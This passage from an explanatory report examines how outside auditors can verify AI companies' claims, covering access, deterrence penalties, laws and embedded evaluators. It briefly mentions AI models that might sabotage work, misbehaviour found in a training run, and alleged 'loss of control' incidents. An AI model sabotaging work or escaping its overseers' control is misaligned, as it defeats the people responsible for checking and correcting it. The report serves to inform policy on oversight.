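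### Why the top two levels were out of reach

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Much of this judgement follows from the requirements in their proposal's table.

AAL-3 calls for cryptographic evidence of how a company trained its models, but existing methods for checking training histories aren't ready for large models. It also calls for compute accounting, tracking a company's computing power closely enough to notice an undisclosed training run, which the researchers consider technically challenging. Auditors also have no agreed standard for how much a model must change to invalidate an earlier result.

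AAL-4 would add hardware that attests to what it ran, destructive tests of sample chips for tampering, and record-keeping software mathematically proven correct. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies would have to repeat one another's work, and governments would probably have to take part. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by early to mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027. The last two dates depended on large investments beginning soon.

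Outside evaluations at the time fell far short of even AAL-2. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few had examined non-public material. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of a report by the AI company Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. The report covered the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage work.

Work since then has mostly been preparatory. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met on 17 May to discuss how to produce evidence about AI systems from training to deployment. FAR.AI, a research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hosted the event. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that AVERI, a think tank for frontier AI auditing, is planning pilot audits. These efforts may help develop the missing methods, but they don't themselves bring AAL-3 into use.

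Some companies have moved towards embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Goyal and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of such an arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm. Goyal and colleagues expect embedded evaluators to have much deeper access than other outside auditors but less independence. METR's investigation at OpenAI, which concerned a single incident, was narrower than AAL-2 would require.

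### Secrecy and secure access

Companies have concerns about auditors' access beyond losing their weights and customers' records. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with ordinary query access extracted training data from a model, inferred some of its design or trained a cheaper imitation. Brundage and colleagues add that a leak could help someone steal or sabotage a model. Export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing some material. An auditor who works for several competitors could also carry information between them.

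Brundage and colleagues respond with arrangements from other industries:

- Auditors can work at the company's premises, or on monitored devices that prevent copying.
- In company mergers, a separate "clean team" examines confidential files in an isolated "clean room" and takes no part in business decisions that could benefit from them.
- Different auditors can examine different parts of the company, so that nobody holds every secret.
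- Contracts can make auditors liable for leaks, and professional bodies can punish them.

Some of these protections make deception harder to detect. If auditors work on the company's devices, the company may be able to see their questions and prepare for the next round. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that also prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. If the work is split so that one auditor sees only the lender's applications and another sees only its settings, both may miss a higher cut-off for a postcode where most applicants are women. A lead auditor therefore has to be able to compare their findings.

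Sealed hardware could protect both sides. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tested this approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute using Nvidia's H100 chips, but only on small systems that no customer used.

A company may still refuse access, citing secrecy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if the company can't justify the refusal, the auditor should count it against the company, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. Some refusals are legitimate, so an independent mediator would settle disputes. If the lender won't share its weights but lets the auditor run the model on sealed hardware, the auditor has little reason to object. If the lender refuses both and also won't let the auditor contact customers, the report should state that nobody outside the lender could check its answers.

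## Rules, payment and penalties that make false information costly

A lender that refuses every check, or passes one with false answers, loses nothing unless a law, a contract or its customers make it pay. Whether a penalty is large enough depends on how often the company would incur it. Let p be the chance that an auditor detects the false information, F the penalty, and G the company's gain from misreporting. Misreporting doesn't pay if:

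p × F > G

The penalty therefore has to exceed G ÷ p. In the lender's ordinary audit, 50 verification queries had an 18 per cent chance of exposing the altered answers, so the penalty must be about 5.5 times the gain. When the auditor hid which questions counted, the chance rose to 68 per cent, so a penalty of about 1.5 times the gain is enough. If passing is worth $2 million to the lender, the penalty has to be about $11 million in the first case and $3 million in the second.

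The lender could reduce its 68 per cent chance of being caught by altering fewer answers and accepting a higher risk of failing. With 450 changes, the chance of being caught was 36 per cent, so the penalty would need to be about 2.8 times the gain to deter it.

The formula assumes that the lender keeps its gain even if an auditor catches the lender. If a regulator also takes the gain back, F only has to exceed G × (1 − p) ÷ p, which is 4.5 times the gain when the chance of being caught is 18 per cent and about half the gain when it is 68 per cent.

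### What the formula leaves out

Detection doesn't always lead to punishment. If authorities penalise only half of the companies that auditors catch, the lender's penalty in the ordinary audit has to be 11 times the gain. Delay also weakens the threat, because the managers who misreport may have left before a fine arrives.

Damage to reputation can add to the penalty, but unevenly. Scholl contrasts Arthur Andersen, which lost its clients after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, with the accountants of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who paid a fine of $745,000. A lender's customers may never hear about a failed audit, or may have nowhere else to borrow.

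The formula also treats the company as one person, but a manager whose bonus depends on passing the audit can gain from false information while shareholders pay the fine. A much smaller penalty on the manager, or the prospect of prosecution, could deter the manager more than a fine on the company would.

Heavy penalties can also backfire if they apply to honest mistakes. A lender that risks a large fine for any wrong figure has reason to supply as few figures as possible. A penalty for misleading an auditor therefore works better alongside a duty to answer the auditor's questions and a chance to correct errors.

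### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditors also have a reason to give false information, because reporting a problem may lose them the client, and overlooking it hurts them only if somebody checks. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tests whether changing these incentives changes what auditors report. The study took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator.

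The two-year experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is mostly soot and dust. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. If every plant the auditors reported was really over the limit, 52 of every 93 plants that passed, or 56 per cent, were also over it. The regulator therefore learned almost nothing from a pass, as in the earlier example where every non-compliant firm could fake one.

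Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary, and the reduction came mainly from the worst polluters.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment without repeat checks, for example, might achieve much less.

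The result may apply only partly to AI. The reform gave pollution auditors a reason to report truthfully, and an honest one can measure emissions by putting a probe in the chimney. But a company can still give an honest AI auditor altered answers or a substitute model, so better incentives have to be combined with the technical checks described earlier.

Repeating an AI test is also harder. The model may change between tests unless the company commits to a fixed version of its files, and the second team needs the same access as the first. Random assignment requires a pool of qualified auditors, and few exist for the largest models. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that polluted heavily, so its owners had reason to care about the report's findings.

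The lender is more like Gujarat's plants than a frontier model developer is, because there are many lenders, the test is cheap to repeat, and a regulator can set a numerical tolerance.

### What the law requires

European and American rules differ in whether the person examining the company has to test its statements.

| Rule | Who examines the company | May they rely on its statements? |
|---|---|---|
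| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Yes, but the Commission may test the model |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | The company itself; national authorities if they choose | Yes, but authorities may demand data and run tests |
| EU Digital Services Act | An auditor the platform hires | No |
| US order against Facebook (2019) | An assessor whom the regulator can approve or remove | Not primarily |
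| California SB 813 | Verifiers that the state will recognise | Depends on standards still to be written |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year | Unclear |
| New York RAISE Act | A state office | Yes; the act requires no outside audit |

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate risks on a European scale, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also request access to the model through an interface or by other means, including source code.

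Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information or for refusing access to its model. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026, but the articles do not require it to test every answer it receives.

The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, under rules that apply from December 2027. Even then, a lender that builds its own classifier will assess its own compliance, without an outside auditor. National authorities can demand the lender's documents and datasets, and sometimes its source code.

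Article 99 caps fines for misleading those authorities at 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, and fines for breaking the high-risk rules at 3 per cent or €15 million. A large lender that admits a breach therefore risks a fine of 3 per cent of turnover. If it lies and an authority catches it, it risks 4 per cent, assuming the authority can impose both fines in full. On those figures, lying carries a lower expected fine unless the chance of detection exceeds 75 per cent. Authorities can reduce this incentive to lie by fining cooperative companies less than the maximum.

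Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms choose and pay the auditors who check them each year. Platforms must give auditors access to relevant data and premises, answer their questions, and not hamper or unduly influence the audit. Auditors can't accept fees that depend on the result, audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, or sell it related services for a year before or after an audit. The Commission's 2024 rules require enough evidence for a "reasonable level of assurance", so simply accepting a platform's account would not be enough.

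The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of turnover for breaching the act, including by failing in its duties to auditors, and up to 1 per cent for misleading the Commission in reply to a request for information.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set the clearest limit on how far assessors can rely on management in its 2019 order against Facebook, which followed violations of an earlier privacy order. Assessors must gather facts, take samples and run tests themselves, and must not rely primarily on management's assertions. The assessor under the earlier order had judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for 2015 to 2017, although the company had learned in 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained users' data.

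The order also forbids Facebook to misrepresent anything to the assessor. It adds the personal liability that the deterrence formula omits, because Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must certify compliance themselves and risk civil and criminal penalties if a certification is false. The order binds only Facebook and concerns privacy, so it is a model for AI rules rather than a general duty.

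### State laws on frontier models

California's legislature has passed SB 813, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would check AI developers, by 1 January 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). The agency will convene working groups to set these organisations' standards and procedures, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Those standards will determine whether a verifier has to test a company's evidence. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering audits.

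An earlier California law, SB 53, prohibits frontier model developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. With an 18 per cent chance of detection, a single fine of that size would deter only violations worth less than $180,000 to the company, which is very little for one that earns billions.

Illinois went further on auditing. SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules on access to the results, their retention and their publication, according to the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and commented on the bill's wording. The coalition's summary doesn't mention a minimum amount of testing. If the law requires only that an audit take place, an auditor could comply by reading a company's safety plan and asking whether staff follow it,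 so the law's effect will depend on what auditors have to examine.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. False statements carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The new state office can question what it receives, but no outside auditor has to check the information first.

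State prosecutors can also act without an audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Unlike a voluntary evaluator, a court can order a company to produce documents and its staff to testify under oath.

### The White House accord

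On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks only its reputation.

The accord also lets the companies decide what counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. If the lender signed a similar pledge, it could hire the consultants who designed its classifier to audit it.

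### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to embed evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give METR such access. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

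The table compares three of the arrangements. It draws on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary that quotes Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
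| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, starting in December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A few models, selected tests and records |
| Power to publish | Anthropic can't veto findings | Two reports; limits on using what staff say | Controls its own report, but can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
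| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can challenge in public | OpenAI can request them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them; Transluce can disclose their effect |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that researchers complained the programme falls short. None of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging system where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

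The scope is also narrow. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run at OpenAI, and this phase does not include the broader assessment METR proposed. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An auditor would leave a similar gap by examining the lender's test procedures but not its treatment of customers.

Under Apollo's terms on staff statements, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees are likely to risk contacting them after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to additional people.

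Apollo also can't publish information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Seeking corroboration is sound practice, but an assessor without access to internal messages often won't be able to find an independent record. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can at least disclose this and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

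Short deadlines can weaken an assessment as much as limited access can. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that evaluators use to disclose their working conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### Who pays, and who may publish

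Neither METR nor Transluce accepts payment for these assessments, although OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR, but that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR has acknowledged that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". An evaluator that loses access can't study unreleased models, so a company can pressure it without paying a fee.

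NPR notes that Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products to companies. Goodfire's work at OpenAI will be closer to consulting than to auditing, because its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers.

The right to publish matters because a company can otherwise keep an unfavourable result to itself. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but a report published after the repair should still describe the original problem.

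If a company can remove the evidence, readers still depend on the evaluator, even when the evaluator has a right to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) stated METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The assessment was separate from the embedded programme and began before it.

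ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. His argument may be right, but outsiders cannot test it. A second auditor, or a regulator bound by secrecy, could read the unredacted report and check whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Transluce has a similar arrangement, under which a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings, although that committee belongs to the organisation under assessment.

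METR did publish a disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. METR read a private version of Anthropic's report and other unpublished data before reaching this judgement.

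### Private auditors or public inspectors

The case for private auditors is that they can pay specialists well, change their methods quickly and work for several companies. Scholl describes, then rejects, the argument for independent verification organisations. Its supporters want governments to set safety standards and license private firms to check that developers meet them. Developers that took part would gain some protection from lawsuits, and the firms would compete to improve their tests.

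Public inspectors can't lose a client by reporting bad news. A legislature can also give them powers to enter premises, demand records and punish false answers, and no contract with the audited company will fully match those powers. But governments often pay less than AI companies and recruit more slowly.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared audits in nine settings, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies tended to take more control where the risks to others were severe, the information was sensitive and checking was costly. They therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle black-box tests and reviews of governance and security.

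Stein and colleagues estimate that this might take hundreds of people in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States, though they call their figures rough. They also compare how governments have divided the work, but they don't measure which arrangement catches the most false information.

The main objection to private auditing is capture, in which an auditor comes to serve the company it should check. Scholl argues that a licence doesn't prevent capture. The credit-rating agencies that competed for banks' business before the 2008 crash had government certification, but any penalty for a generous rating came about a decade later and never threatened a firm's survival.

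Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would remove the company's choice of auditor. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition meant to improve the tests. But auditors can still compete on accuracy. Gujarat's second-year bonus rewarded readings that matched the repeat measurements, and an AI regulator could give more work to auditors whose findings a repeat check confirms.

Auditors can also be captured through friendship with a company's staff. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls embedding auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warns that auditors who join staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them. But he also insists that auditors need access to people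 more than to documents, so keeping them out of the building would also hinder their work.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is only partly apt, because a regulator appoints a bank's inspectors and the law backs their demands, whereas Anthropic chose METR and the two agreed on the terms. Public inspectors can also be too deferential to the banks they examine, as the finance professor David Beim found in 2009 when he reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of banks.

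Regularly rotating evaluators between companies would limit such attachments, though each new team would need time to learn the systems. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address financial interests and job offers more easily than friendships.

For the lender, a regulator could combine the two approaches with fairly ordinary tools. Lenders would pay a levy into a common fund, and the regulator would assign private auditors at random, repeat some of their tests with its own staff, and fine any lender that misled them. Private firms would do most of the auditing, so the regulator would need only a few specialists. For the developers of the largest models, random assignment is difficult because qualified auditors are scarce, and the team repeating the tests would need access that those companies have so far granted to very few outsiders.
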